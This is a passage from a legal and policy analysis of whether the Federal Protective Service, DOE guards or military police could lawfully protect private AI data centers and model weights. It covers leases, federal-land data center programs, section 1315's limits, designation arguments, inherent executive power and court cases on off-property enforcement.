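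The critic's argument is strong against a lease that is purely a pretext, but weaker than it seems against leases with mixed motives. Under Section 1315, FPS's authority depends on whether the government occupies the property, not on why. If an agency has real work to do in the building, and the lease satisfies the spending and competition rules on that basis, it should not matter that both sides also welcomed FPS's presence, since tenants, including agencies, often choose offices partly for security.

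AI testing could create that kind of need. If an agency had to test advanced models before release, and a developer would not let an unreleased model's weights leave its campus, the testers would have to work there. That would explain why the agency needs space in this building rather than a cheaper one across town, and why rent is a proper use of testing money. The agency would also leave a paper trail like the one in Portland, with orders for equipment its staff actually use.

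Such a lease would protect only the test laboratory and any copy of the weights in it. To cover the main training halls, the agency would have to lease those too, and a testing program does not need them. Leases that are easier to justify are therefore likely to cover less of the developer's property. I expect this problem, more than any doubt about motives, to defeat most attempts to protect a whole campus by leasing part of it.

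A private facility can house a federal office and still be protected by private guards, as nuclear power plants show. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, keeps resident inspectors at the country's operating plants all year, and its rules require plant owners to give them rent-free offices on request. The armed guards who protect the reactors work for the owners or their contractors, under security standards that the commission sets.

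## Private data centers built on federal land

An AI company can lease land from a federal agency and build a data center on it at its own expense. The government still owns the land, while the company owns the building and the machines inside. Section 1315(a) covers property the government owns, so this looks like a more direct way to get FPS protection than renting space to a federal tenant. But the land on offer comes from the Energy and Defense Departments, which already have their own guards and police.

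### The sites and the companies

In July 2025, the U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) chose four sites for private AI data centers from the 16 candidates it had listed in April: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky, and Savannah River in South Carolina. DOE's solicitation for Oak Ridge, *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), cites four executive orders on AI, data center permitting, nuclear reactors and energy, which direct agencies to use federal assets.

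The results so far are mixed. In July 2026, DOE selected the investment firm Brookfield to develop and operate a 1.8-gigawatt campus at Paducah, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). The department expects private investors to contribute more than $100 billion and construction to finish in 2031. That same month, the National Nuclear Security Administration, DOE's nuclear weapons agency, picked the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a 1-gigawatt data center at Savannah River. NNSA (2026) said this was not a final award and that any agreement would depend on security evaluations, among other things. DOE is not accepting the proposals it requested for Oak Ridge, Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* (August 2026). It has shifted its focus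 to Kentucky and to Ohio, where it announced a project at another former uranium plant in March.

The military has similar plans. Defense One's *The Air Force wants to put private AI data centers* (2025) reported that the Air Force offered more than 3,000 acres on five bases in October 2025. It has since added three bases in Alaska. One of the original five, Arnold in Tennessee, attracted no proposals. In March, Bloomberg Government's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026) reported that the Army had chosen the investment firm Carlyle for Fort Bliss, Texas, and the data center operator CyrusOne for Dugway Proving Ground, Utah, with 50-year leases planned at both. These selections were for negotiation, and the agencies announced no signed lease at Paducah, Savannah River, Fort Bliss or Dugway when they named the companies, so the solicitations are the best guide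 to the terms.

### What the solicitations offer by way of security

DOE offered bidders at Oak Ridge very little protection. The lease would cover only the use of the land. Utilities and other government services, which would presumably include guards, would have to be negotiated. Neither of the two areas had any site-specific security protocols or access restrictions. A state highway ran through one of them, which was outside the fence of the neighboring national laboratory. The tenant would have to pay for any fence DOE considered necessary, and the fence could not keep DOE out in an emergency.

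The U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) was much stricter about who the tenant was. Bidders had to be majority American-owned and pass a review for foreign influence, which would continue throughout the lease. The tenant would have to give notice of new directors, certain foreign investors, and internet-connected equipment from countries of concern. DOE could end the lease if it found a serious risk that the tenant could not reduce. These conditions might protect model weights more than police patrols would, because a compromised supplier or investor does not have to break into the site.

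Edwards Air Force Base's *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?* advertises parcels in California with the "security and tax benefits of military-patrolled federal property", but it also says the Air Force will try to move the base fence so that the data center has its own entrance, separate from base security. If the Air Force cannot move the fence, the company's builders and operators will have to meet the base's security requirements. A company would therefore get the full protection of the base's gates only if the fence stayed where it is. Military patrols might still cover a data center outside the fence, but the Air Force does not promise them.

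The Air Force also expects the data centers to serve mainly commercial customers and does not guarantee that it will use them. Its main interests are the rent and, where the developer builds a power source, first claim on the electricity during a grid outage.

### Applying section 1315(a) to leased ground

Section 1315(a) lists "grounds" separately from buildings. The federal government still owns land it leases out, so it owns the ground under a private data center at Paducah or Fort Bliss even if a company has the right to use it for 50 years.

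Ownership of the building depends on the lease, because under ordinary property law a building becomes part of the land it stands on unless the parties agree otherwise. Both DOE and the Air Force intend the company to own the data center. At Oak Ridge, DOE could keep the building without paying for it when the lease ended; otherwise, the tenant would have to demolish it. The building would be private for the whole lease and might become federal property only at its end. A lease could instead give the government title from the start, which would make the building "owned" under section 1315, but the company and its lenders would give up a very expensive asset.

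The government would not occupy the building either, unless an agency took space there. That could happen at Oak Ridge, where DOE's listed goals for one of the areas include supporting the national laboratory's own computing needs from October 2028. A data hall that the laboratory rented and used would raise the same questions as any other federal tenancy.

The case for protecting the people inside may be stronger than the case for protecting the building. Section 1315 covers "persons on the property" and does not require them to work for the government. A technician in a private server hall is also on federally owned ground, so an officer assigned to protect that ground could reasonably respond to a shooting in the hall and investigate it afterward. This reasoning does not extend to the model's weights, which belong to the company and can be copied without harming the land or anyone on it.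 On this reading, building on federal land would protect an AI company's staff more than its model.

Read literally, however, "grounds" would cover all federally owned land, which is more than a quarter of the land in the United States and includes land under private ski lodges and cattle pens. Nobody thinks FPS has to guard those. It most likely has no such duty because of the limit in the opening words of subsection (a).

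Under subsection (d), the Secretary of Energy could still ask DHS to send FPS officers to a leased site if DOE had "charge or control" of it. DOE would probably meet that condition, since under the Oak Ridge terms it could enter the site, veto subleases and restrict how the tenant used the land. This is the clearest legal route for FPS onto federal land with a private data center. But DOE would have to make the request, and it would need a reason to prefer FPS to its own guards.

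### The land that Part 139 leaves out

Even if FPS officers came to a data center on federal land, the agency's rules of conduct might not apply there. Part 139 of the Code of Federal Regulations defines "Federal facility" to exclude public domain land, including any improvements on it, and withdrawn land. Public domain land is land the government has held since it acquired the territory, often from another country. Withdrawn land is land it has closed to some or all of the usual public uses, typically to reserve it for a purpose such as a weapons range.

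Whether these exclusions apply depends more on how the government came to hold the land than on what is built there. The government acquired the Oak Ridge land in 1942 and also obtained most of the Paducah and Savannah River land from private owners, so the exclusions should not affect those sites. Much of Idaho National Laboratory and Dugway is withdrawn land, which the exclusions may cover. Identical data centers at Savannah River in South Carolina and Dugway in Utah could therefore be treated differently.

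Part 139 applies to "Federal property", which includes both facilities and "Federal grounds", and it defines grounds as everything outside a facility that the government owns, occupies or secures. Read literally, this means withdrawn desert counts as grounds even though it is not a facility. DHS is very unlikely to have meant to exclude land in one definition and include it in the next, and a defendant facing a month in jail would have a good argument that it did not.

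Selling computing to businesses is a nonmilitary activity even on an Air Force base, so the limit to "nonmilitary activities" would not exclude a commercial data center there. The data center would still fail the definition because no federal employees or contractors' workers regularly occupy it; its staff work for the tenant. The same is true at DOE sites, where the leased land could count as grounds but the building would not be a facility.

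The exclusions probably make no difference at most of these sites for now, because DHS does not apply Part 139 to agencies that get their security elsewhere.

### Energy Department guards

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 lets DOE authorize its protective forces, most of whom work for contractors, to carry guns and make arrests (42 U.S.C. 2201(k)). They may make arrests only to enforce laws about federal property in the custody of DOE or its contractors, or the Act's criminal provisions. Contractors' guards may arrest only someone who is in the area of the offense or fleeing directly from it.

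A company's servers and weights are not federal property, so a DOE guard could not use this power to arrest a technician for stealing them. The power is narrower than the one in section 1315, under which an officer on duty may arrest someone for any federal felony.

The Atomic Energy Act is more useful against trespassers. Under 42 U.S.C. 2278a, DOE may make rules against unauthorized entry to real property in its custody. If a fence or wall encloses the site, breaking those rules can mean up to a year in prison, compared with 30 days under Part 139. A leased campus is arguably still in DOE's custody, because DOE owns the land and keeps rights over it as landlord. If DOE applied its trespass rules there and posted the required notices, its guards could arrest someone who climbed the fence, but they would find it much harder to arrest an employee whom the company had let in.

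Guards at a DOE site may not be close enough to help protect a private data center there. According to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026), DOE expects the cleanup at Paducah to last until 2065. It will therefore probably need some security there for decades, but guards at a nuclear site would still have to prioritize its nuclear material over a tenant's computers.

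### Military police and civilian officers on bases

In 2015, Congress gave the Defense Department its own version of section 1315. 10 U.S.C. 2672, *Protection of buildings, grounds, property, and persons*, requires the Secretary of Defense to protect property under the department's "jurisdiction, custody, or control" and the people on it. The Secretary may give military or civilian personnel powers much like those of FPS officers, including the power to make arrests for federal felonies.

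This wording suits a private data center better than "owned or occupied." Jurisdiction alone is enough, so it may not matter that a company owns the building. A tenant could argue that its whole campus is under the department's jurisdiction because it stands on a base. The department could reply that the statute does not specify how much protection it must provide, and that patrolling the road outside is enough. The power to investigate would still fit stolen weights poorly, because the offense must be against property under the department's jurisdiction, custody or control, or against people there.

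Two Supreme Court decisions suggest that a private lease would not end federal authority over the land. In *Humble Pipe Line Co. v. Waggonner* (1964), Louisiana tried to tax the equipment of companies that had leased land for oil and gas on Barksdale Air Force Base. The Court held that the leases had not ended exclusive federal jurisdiction over the land. If a data center parcel also remained under exclusive federal jurisdiction, burglary of the company's building would be a federal offense through the Assimilative Crimes Act. In *United States v. Apel* (2014), the Court allowed the government to prosecute a protester whom a base commander had banned, even though the protester had entered only a protest area beside a public highway, outside the base's secured section. Fencing a data center off from the rest of a base would therefore not necessarily place it outside the base, though a company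 with a 50-year lease has a stronger right to control its parcel than the public has on a road.

Subsections (j) and (l) of section 2672 let FPS keep protecting the buildings it already guards but give it no new duty on military bases. Subsection (j) preserves DHS's authority over other federal agencies' facilities, including GSA property, when they are off a military installation. Subsection (l) adds that nothing in section 2672 restricts DHS's authority under the Homeland Security Act.

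The table compares how the three laws apply to a company-owned data center on leased federal land, with no agency working inside.

| | Section 1315 | Atomic Energy Act | 10 U.S.C. 2672 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would come | FPS, at the landlord agency's request | DOE's protective force | Military police or civilian Defense Department officers |
| The leased ground | Yes, if DHS takes on the job | Arguably, for trespass | Yes |
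| The company's building | Doubtful, though the people in it are arguably covered | Doubtful, except for trespass | Arguably |
| The company's weights | No | No | No |

FPS would have its best chance of covering a private data center on land that GSA controls, where it is normally the police force already and needs no request from another department. The Energy Department and military programs do not use such land. At the sites they offer, a company can realistically expect, at most, another federal force to patrol the surrounding land and arrest people who break in from outside. The company would need to negotiate even that before signing the lease, since the Oak Ridge terms included no government services by default. It would still have to hire its own guards for the server halls.

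## Whether an official could designate a private facility for protection

Section 1315 has no procedure for the Secretary of Homeland Security to designate a place for federal protection, including a private site that matters to national security. The section uses the word "designate" only for the DHS employees who receive police powers. It sets no criteria for choosing a site and has no process for an owner to apply.

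Two provisions come close to letting an official designate a private building for protection, but neither does. Under subsection (d), the Secretary may extend FPS's regulations to a property once the federal agency that controls it has asked for officers there. The note in the U.S. Code on delegating a building's protection only lets the Secretary transfer an existing responsibility to another federal agency.

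The FPS Director's 2020 designation memoranda limited each officer to "law enforcement functions on the federal property assigned to you by FPS", according to the DHS Office of Inspector General. FPS could choose which building an officer guarded, but only from buildings that were already federal.

### A four-step argument for doing it anyway

A government lawyer who had to find a way would probably argue like this:

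1. Subsection (a) tells the Secretary to protect property "secured" by the federal government, which must include some property the government neither owns nor occupies.
2. Clause (F) of subsection (b)(2) lets officers carry out other activities "for the promotion of homeland security" that the Secretary prescribes.
3. A data center that holds the weights of a leading AI model is critical infrastructure, and protecting critical infrastructure promotes homeland security.
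4. The Secretary may therefore prescribe the protection of that data center as an activity and assign officers to it.

There is some basis for arguing that an official could designate a private facility for protection. The Department of Homeland Security has described the 2002 Act as an effort to better protect the country's assets and critical infrastructure. The company would welcome the officers, so nobody would be taking its property. A Secretary who faced a credible threat to a data center might well sign the order first and leave the courts to decide later whether it was lawful.

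The first step is weak because "secured" probably requires some other law to put the government in charge of a building's security, and a declaration by the Secretary under section 1315 would not be such a law. Patterson (2013), then the director of FPS, also left out "secured" when telling a Senate committee that the Secretary designates officers to protect property "owned or occupied" by the government. This is one sentence of testimony, not a legal opinion, but it matches the statute's wording on officers.

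### What clause (F) lets the Secretary prescribe

The argument that an official could designate a private facility relies mostly on clause (F). Its wording is broad, and "homeland security" ordinarily means much more than guarding buildings. The clause just before it, on investigations, refers to property the federal government owns or occupies, and Congress could have put the same limit in (F).

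*Loper Bright* could also help the government somewhat, even though it ended judicial deference to agencies. The Court accepted that Congress sometimes gives an agency discretion, and "as the Secretary may prescribe" looks like such a grant. If so, a judge would have to respect the Secretary's choices within the grant, but would decide independently how far it goes.

Clause (F) probably does not extend to a private data center. Like the other five powers, it applies only during official duties connected to property the government owns or occupies, so it seems to add to what officers can do on that duty without creating a duty elsewhere. For example, the Secretary could use it to have officers run evacuation drills at a federal courthouse.

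Courts also tend to read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it, as the Supreme Court did when it narrowed an obstruction law in *Fischer v. United States* (2024). The specific items in section 1315 are ordinary police powers, such as carrying guns and serving warrants, and choosing which private companies get federal police protection is a different sort of power.

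The broad reading would also make much of the section pointless. If clause (F) let the Secretary send officers anywhere for any homeland security purpose, the Secretary could ignore both the "to the extent necessary" limit on work outside federal property and the rule that an agency head must first request officers.

The section's title refers to the "protection of public property", which supports the same reading. Congress replaced the title along with the text in 2002, so it deserves a little more weight than a heading added later by the Code's editors.

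Officials and outside lawyers have mostly read clause (F) narrowly too. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Law Enforcement and the Portland Protests* (2020) read it together with the provisions on work outside federal property and concluded that officers' actions must be connected to protecting federal property or investigating an offense against it. It cautioned that few courts had interpreted these provisions. The Brennan Center's *Inside the Federal Protective Service, Homeland Security’s Domestic Police Force* (2024), a critical study by a legal advocacy group, reported that FPS policy suggests the DHS general counsel requires the "other activities" to relate to federal property. The group did not consider this interpretation binding and wants Congress to repeal the clause.

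In October 2025, DHS's acting general counsel, Joseph Mazzara, told FPS staff in a memo that there was "no legal barrier" to acting off federal property, according to The Handbasket's *DHS top lawyer says 'no legal barrier' to actions officers can take*. Even this very aggressive memo required the action to have a reasonable nexus to protecting federal property. Under *Loper Bright*, an agency's reading can still help persuade a court, particularly if the agency has held it consistently. A Secretary who tried to designate a private data center would have a weaker case because the designation would abandon the department's earlier reading.

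DHS has not always limited its work to federal property, though. The Brennan Center found that FPS policy allows officers to join terrorism and other task forces that have no connection to federal property. It also described how another DHS office, with a similar catchall in its mission, decided in 2020 that it could collect intelligence on people protesting against Confederate monuments. These examples show that officials can stretch loose wording for some time before anyone stops them, but they are weaker evidence that FPS could guard a private building. The FBI runs the terrorism task forces and has its own authority over the crimes they investigate, so an FPS officer on one might help investigate a plot to steal model weights without treating the data center as protected property.

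The Secretary would also need the Attorney General's cooperation. The Attorney General approved the guidelines for using section 1315 powers in February 2005, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *DHS Had Authority to Deploy Federal Law Enforcement Officers* (2021). If those guidelines do not cover guarding private companies, the Secretary could not add that duty alone.

### Designations that do exist

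The third step, that the data center is critical infrastructure, may well be true, but it doesn't have the legal effect the argument depends on. Federal law has several labels for important places and events, and their legal effects are quite different.

| Label | What it applies to | Main effect | Does it bring federal officers to guard a private site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | Systems and assets that meet a statutory definition | Advice, planning and information sharing | No |
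| High-risk chemical facility (lapsed in 2023) | A particular site | The owner had to meet federal security standards | No |
| National Special Security Event | An event | The Secret Service leads security planning | Yes, for the event |

Under 42 U.S.C. 5195c(e), critical infrastructure means systems and assets so vital that their incapacity or destruction would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. A facility that meets this definition qualifies without an official designating it. A large AI data center might qualify if hospitals, banks and government agencies depended on it every day. A data center used only to train new models would be a harder case, since destroying it might delay the next model without interrupting any service. The definition also fits theft awkwardly, because it concerns harm from an asset's incapacity or destruction, and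 copying a model's weights causes neither, though a lawyer could argue that a rival government's possession of the weights would itself harm security.

Section 1315 never mentions critical infrastructure. Congress dealt with it elsewhere in the 2002 Act, where it told DHS to assess vulnerabilities, recommend protective measures and work with private owners. It also protected sensitive information that owners volunteer to the government. Since Congress chose advice and information sharing for private infrastructure in the same law, it is hard to believe that it also meant clause (F) to provide police.

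The number of eligible sites would be another problem. Power plants, hospitals, banks, water systems and phone networks can all be critical infrastructure, and private companies own much of it. If the "critical infrastructure" label were enough, the Secretary could put federal police at almost any large business in the country. Courts expect Congress to speak clearly when it grants a power that large, and a catchall at the end of a list of police powers is unlikely to meet that standard.

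The Federal Protective Service (FPS) uses the term "critical infrastructure" for government property. An archived FPS mission statement refers to threats against "the U.S. Government’s critical infrastructure" and against the people who provide or receive government services.

The chemical program is the closest example of DHS designating private facilities. Under a law passed after the 2002 Act, the department identified chemical sites that terrorists might attack or steal from, and it required their owners to write and follow security plans. DHS inspectors checked the plans, but the owners still hired the guards. Congress let the program lapse in July 2023. A similar law for AI data centers could greatly improve the security of model weights without involving FPS.

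Designation as a National Special Security Event comes closest to what an AI company might want. Under 18 U.S.C. 3056(e), the Secret Service may plan and carry out security at "special events of national significance", as determined by the President. The Congressional Research Service's *Special Event Security and National Special Security Events* (2024) describes the Secretary of Homeland Security as the President's representative in these decisions. The designation can cover a privately owned building, such as the United Center in Chicago, which hosted the 2024 Democratic National Convention.

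Under 18 U.S.C. 1752, it is also a federal crime to knowingly enter a restricted area around one of these events without lawful authority. The maximum sentence is usually one year in prison, or ten if the person carries a deadly weapon. During the convention, one could reasonably say that the federal government had "secured" a private arena, because a separate statute authorized it to run security there. Section 1315 has no comparable provision for private buildings.

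The President probably could not use the event law to protect a data center for long. A summit of world leaders held on the campus might qualify for a day or two. Training a model, which can take months, is an industrial process rather than an event, and storing the finished weights has no end date. The designation would also put the Secret Service in charge, so it would not expand FPS's authority.

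### When FPS has worked at sites the government does not own

FPS officers also deploy away from federal office buildings, and preliminary GAO work in 2022 suggested that these deployments had increased. Past cases of FPS guarding private sites on the Secretary's order alone would strengthen the case for designation, but the known deployments mostly involve a federal agency or federal property.

GAO reported that FPS has provided security under agreements to help individual agencies for a short time or in specific situations, such as at hurricane sites for the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and at facilities near the southwest border for Customs and Border Protection. FEMA may set up a relief center in a rented shop or a borrowed school gym. While its staff work there, the government arguably occupies the space, so FPS can protect it under section 1315 without a designation.

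After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, FPS, then part of ICE, hired armed guards from the security company Blackwater. The DHS Office of Inspector General reviewed the contract in its *Management Advisory Report on Armed Guard Services provided by Blackwater Security Consulting* (2006). The office's *ICE’s Management of 2005 Gulf Coast Hurricanes Mission Assignment Funding* (2009) concerns the money ICE received for its work after the 2005 hurricanes. A mission assignment is an order from FEMA for another agency to carry out a disaster task, usually at FEMA's expense.

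The Stafford Act, the law behind mission assignments, lets the President direct agencies to use the authority and resources they already have. A mission assignment can therefore order and fund an FPS deployment, but it does not give FPS officers new police powers. If a hurricane knocked out power at a private data center, that would not make the building a FEMA site. FEMA would have to move in or find another federal task for FPS to do there.

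In 2021, FEMA helped states run some mass vaccination centers in stadiums and on college campuses. A center staffed by FEMA would resemble a relief center after a hurricane. But there is no clear public account of what FPS did at these centers or what authority it cited, so they are a poor precedent for either side.

When responding to protests, DHS has relied on section 1315 and cited the need to protect nearby federal buildings. The DHS Office of Inspector General counted five occasions between 2015 and early 2021 when the department used the section to designate officers from its other agencies, all to protect federal property and the people on it. One was in Baltimore in 2015, where, according to the Brennan Center, FPS alone sent 400 officers on the theory that unrest might harm federal facilities. DHS had also been concerned about an attack on a private energy company, which would have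 been a good occasion to claim a power to protect private infrastructure, but the reported justification for sending FPS was still the federal buildings.

The June 2020 executive order on protecting monuments has a similar limit. Its opening cited attacks on the lives and property of civilians, but the order directed the Secretary to provide personnel to help protect "Federal monuments, memorials, statues, or property". A statue in a city park did not qualify just because the President valued it. When the Acting Secretary set up a task force four days later, he kept FPS as the lead for federal facilities and property.

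An archived 2016 Federal Protective Service page lists "protecting special events" among its services, but this is not good evidence that the Secretary can send FPS officers to any private venue. FPS can lawfully help at an event without that power, for example by guarding a nearby federal building or assisting an agency that has its own authority over the venue.

### The power to protect federal functions

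If section 1315 did not authorize the protection, the government could rely on the Constitution instead. In its February 2026 brief on the Portland ICE building, the Department of Justice cited *In re Neagle*, an 1890 Supreme Court decision, and claimed that the executive branch has inherent authority to protect federal officials, federal property and "the performance of federal functions". The Portland building has a federal tenant, so the department did not need to show that this authority would cover a private facility without one.

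*Neagle* arose from a threat to kill Justice Stephen Field, who was traveling in California to hear cases. The Attorney General sent a deputy marshal, David Neagle, with him. When David Terry, a former judge, attacked Field in a railroad station dining room, Neagle shot and killed Terry. California arrested Neagle for murder, and the Supreme Court upheld his release. Just Security's *Posse Comitatus Act Meets the President’s “Protective Powers”* says the Court held that the President did not need a statute to assign Neagle to protect Field.

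The dining room in *In re Neagle* was not federal property, which helps an AI company seeking federal protection for its facility. Neagle's authority came from the person he was protecting and the work that person was doing. If an agency's essential work ran on computers in a private data center, the executive might argue that it could protect that work wherever it took place.

*In re Debs* (1895) offers the argument more support. During a national railroad strike, the Supreme Court upheld an injunction against the strike's leaders and said the government could use force to clear obstructions to interstate commerce and the mail. Private companies owned the railroads, but their trains carried the mail for the government. A company whose servers process benefit payments for a federal agency is in a somewhat similar position. However, the Court stressed that Congress had already legislated on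 both commerce and the mail, so the case doesn't show that the President can act without any statute on the subject.

The main precedent against such a designation is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman had seized private steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, arguing that the country needed the steel for its defense. The Supreme Court ruled that he lacked the authority. An AI company that invited federal officers in would be a less sympathetic challenger than steelmakers who lost control of their mills. But the company could consent only for itself, so its consent could not authorize a federal officer to arrest a visitor or a passer-by. *Youngstown* suggests that a facility's importance to national defense would not give the officer that authority either.

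The case for inherent power would thus depend heavily on the threat. If gunmen were about to destroy a data hall that ran a payment system for a federal agency, federal officers who stopped them would be preventing an interruption of government work, and *Neagle* might support them. If a technician were secretly copying a commercial model's weights, the agency's system would keep running and the argument would be much weaker. It would be weaker still at a data center that only trained models for the company's own use, even if an agency planned to buy access to them later.

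Necessity is another obstacle. A Just Security essay about troops in Los Angeles argues that the protective power covers arrests only if they are necessary and incidental to protecting federal property, personnel or functions. On this view, soldiers posted at a federal building could arrest people attacking it, but could not join immigration agents on raids. The military faces extra legal limits on domestic policing, but the test also makes sense for civilian officers relying on the same power. An emergency response to the gunmen might pass that test. A permanent FPS post probably would not, because the company can hire guards, and local police and the FBI can respond to crimes there.

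Some lawyers would reject the argument at an earlier step. Protect Democracy's *Legal Challenges to Improper Deployment of Homeland Security Forces* argues that the President has no inherent authority to command a standing force of armed civilian agents, and needs a statute to deploy them as police. *Neagle* makes an absolute version of this claim hard to defend. But that case involved one deputy marshal protecting a particular person, and the Court also relied on a statute giving marshals the powers of local sheriffs. Extending it to a permanent guard force at private companies would be a big step.

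Officers would risk state prosecution if the Secretary's order turned out to be unlawful. The Congressional Research Service notes that federal officers enforcing federal law are immune from state prosecution if they do only what is "necessary and proper" within their duties. Neagle went free because the Court found that he was doing his duty under federal law. If an FPS officer injured a technician while making an arrest at a private data center, a county prosecutor could charge the officer with assault and argue that the officer had no federal duty there. The officer might still have a defense for following an order that appeared lawful, but FPS would have good reason to ask for a written legal opinion before sending anyone.

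## How far officers may act outside protected property

An AI company that cannot bring its own building under section 1315 might still hope for help from FPS officers guarding a federal tenant next door. Officers may act outside the property they protect on two grounds. Subsection (b)(1) extends their duty to "areas outside the property", but only "to the extent necessary" to protect the property and the people on it. Clause (E) of subsection (b)(2) lets them investigate crimes against the property or those people, whether on or off the property.

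### Two different limits

The off-property clause in (b)(1) sets no distance limit. An officer may cross the street to stop someone throwing rocks at the building, or go several blocks if the danger comes from there. The word "including" introduces the clause in the official text on govinfo, so work outside the property is part of the duty to protect property the government owns or occupies, not a separate duty.

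How far officers may go depends on what "necessary" means. The Supreme Court read the word loosely in *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), holding that Congress's power to pass "necessary and proper" laws covers useful laws as well as indispensable ones. In section 1315 the word limits what officers may do, so a stricter reading fits better, under which they may do only what protecting the building requires. A court would probably still allow for officers having to judge this quickly and with little information.

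The investigation power in clause (E) has no necessity test, but it is limited by what the crime targeted. If someone firebombs a federal office in Ohio and drives to Texas, FPS officers can interview his friends in Texas even though the office is no longer in danger. But investigating means gathering evidence about a particular offense, so officers could not use this power to patrol a street or close it to traffic.

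Both provisions refer to people "on the property", which leaves a gap when those people are elsewhere. For example, FPS protects an agency engineer at her desk in a leased data hall. If a foreign agent follows her home and threatens her family, FPS has a good claim to investigate only if the threat also concerns the hall or her safety there. Otherwise the FBI has the clearer authority.

### The published reading and the leaked memo

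In its January 2025 proposed rule, the Department of Homeland Security wrote that enforcement off the property requires a "nexus", or link, between the officer's action and a crime directed at the property or the people on it. Its example was a person who fires a gun at a federal building from somewhere else. The department claimed authority to investigate "without geographical limitation". It added that FPS already makes arrests away from federal property for federal offenses against the property or people there.

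The nexus works more like a test of relevance than the spatial limit the department called it. It covers a sniper half a mile from the building but may not cover a pickpocket on the public sidewalk outside. The department also restated the test more loosely, as covering off-property conduct that "affects" federal property. Plenty of conduct, such as a food truck taking up the parking spaces outside, affects a building without requiring armed officers to step in.

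In the memo that leaked to The Handbasket in early October 2025, Joseph Mazzara, the department's acting general counsel, wrote that off-property authority is limited by "the edges of the constitution on one side and necessity on the other". The necessity limit also appears in the statute. Mazzara used a nexus test in the memo too, as the previous section noted, and Benjamine Huffman, the official who sent it to staff, referred to a "clear nexus" in his covering email. Read without that test, the quoted limits sound broader than the proposed rule.

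Mazzara's examples show more clearly where he went further. He wrote that officers could cross the street to arrest someone who throws a rock at them, or enter a private home blocks away to deal with a sniper. Both are close to the example in the proposed rule, because in each someone is attacking federal property or the people on it. The Fourth Amendment also generally lets police enter a home without a warrant in an emergency like the one with the sniper.

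He then wrote that officers could put up fences or barriers near federal property to control pedestrians and vehicles, and that this was not limited to the adjacent streets. The proposed rule tied off-property enforcement to a criminal offense against the property, but most of the people a fence turns away have not committed one.

Huffman's email also went beyond section 1315 by applying the guidance "by extension" to any DHS personnel doing protective work at ICE or Customs and Border Protection (CBP) facilities. An ICE agent whom the Secretary has not designated under that section would have to rely on some other law. An FPS employee told The Handbasket that agents were being told they could "go wherever". That overstates what Mazzara wrote, but it may accurately describe how staff understood him.

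### The Broadview fence

The same week, a federal judge had to decide whether DHS could keep this kind of fence. ICE runs a processing center on a dead-end street in Broadview, Illinois, a suburb of Chicago. In late September 2025, federal agencies built a metal fence more than eight feet high across the street and its sidewalks. They built it in the middle of the night and without notice, according to the Village of Broadview's *Verified Emergency Motion for a Temporary Restraining Order & Preliminary Injunction* (2025). The village, which controls the street, complained that fire engines and ambulances could no longer reach the businesses on the other side.

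The government relied on the off-property clause. Bloomberg Government's *ICE Must Remove Fence It Built to Block Illinois Protesters* (2025) reported that DHS claimed a right to protect its buildings "including in areas outside its property if necessary". DHS told the court that protesters had thrown rocks, slashed tires and once poured flour into a gas tank. WTTW News' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Take Down ‘Illegal’ Fence at Broadview Facility* (2025) reported that a government lawyer argued the village was worried about a fire that might happen someday, while the violence against federal staff was happening now.

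Judge LaShonda Hunt ruled for the village on 9 October 2025, six days after it sued. She found that the village would probably succeed in showing that the fence exceeded the agencies' statutory authority. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Village of Broadview v. US Department of Homeland Security* identifies the statutes as section 1315 and the Immigration and Nationality Act. The ruling is therefore the most direct judicial test so far of how the off-property clause applies to a physical barrier.

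The fence had no end date, and this seems to be one feature that hurt the government. Capitol Fax's *Feds lose yet another case* (2025) quotes Hunt's finding that there was "no plan to take the fence down". ICE's acting director had told the village that nothing would change until the demonstrations stopped, and Hunt observed that the demonstrations were a response to ICE's continuing operations. By that reasoning, the fence could have stayed "necessary" for as long as ICE kept working there.

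The other problem was that the fence took control of a street from the local government responsible for it. Nightingale, in *Federal judge orders Illinois ICE facility to remove fencing despite violent riots*, quotes Hunt as writing that the gate created a "quasi-federal zone" where the village could not respond properly to emergencies. Officers who block a road for an hour while they arrest a gunman do not create such a zone, so the ruling leaves room for short closures.

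No higher court reviewed the decision. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, an agreed order on 10 October and three extensions, none of which the government opposed, kept the injunction in force until 12 June 2026. The two sides then agreed to dismiss the case, and Hunt closed it on 23 June without a final ruling. Her decision was therefore an early assessment of who would probably win, and it does not bind other judges. DHS could make the same argument about a different fence, but it would have to explain why it let this order stand for eight months if the fence was necessary.

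The developer of a private compute campus usually owns its internal roads and could invite FPS to fence them. That would remove the conflict with a local government, but the fence would still have to be necessary to protect the federal tenant, because a landowner's permission cannot expand the authority Congress gave officers.

### Sidewalks and plazas in Eugene

Other courts have restricted federal action near federal buildings without interpreting section 1315. *Longworth v. Noem*, the December 2025 case over the "unusual noise" rule in Part 139, was brought by two women who regularly protest outside the federal building in Eugene, Oregon. On 18 November, officers arrested and cited one of them, Chloe Longworth, for using a megaphone on a city sidewalk. The next day an officer threatened to arrest her for yelling. Prosecutors dropped the citation in early December. The Volokh Conspiracy's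 *Court Blocks Federal Restriction on "Loud or Unusual Noise" on City Sidewalks* reproduces much of the ruling.

Judge Ann Aiken based her 14-day order on the First Amendment and did not decide whether DHS could apply its rules beyond the property line at all. Streets and sidewalks are traditional places for public speech, even when they run alongside a government building. Courts had considered the same words, "loud or unusual noise", inside a courthouse and a veterans' center, but Aiken reasoned that a rule that suits a courthouse corridor may be unlawful on a sidewalk. The government had not yet given its reasons for enforcing the rule when she issued the order. The case continued afterward, and a June 2026 motion by the Civil Liberties Defense Center (CLDC, 2026), whose lawyers represent the women, cites a document from the case dated 2 March.

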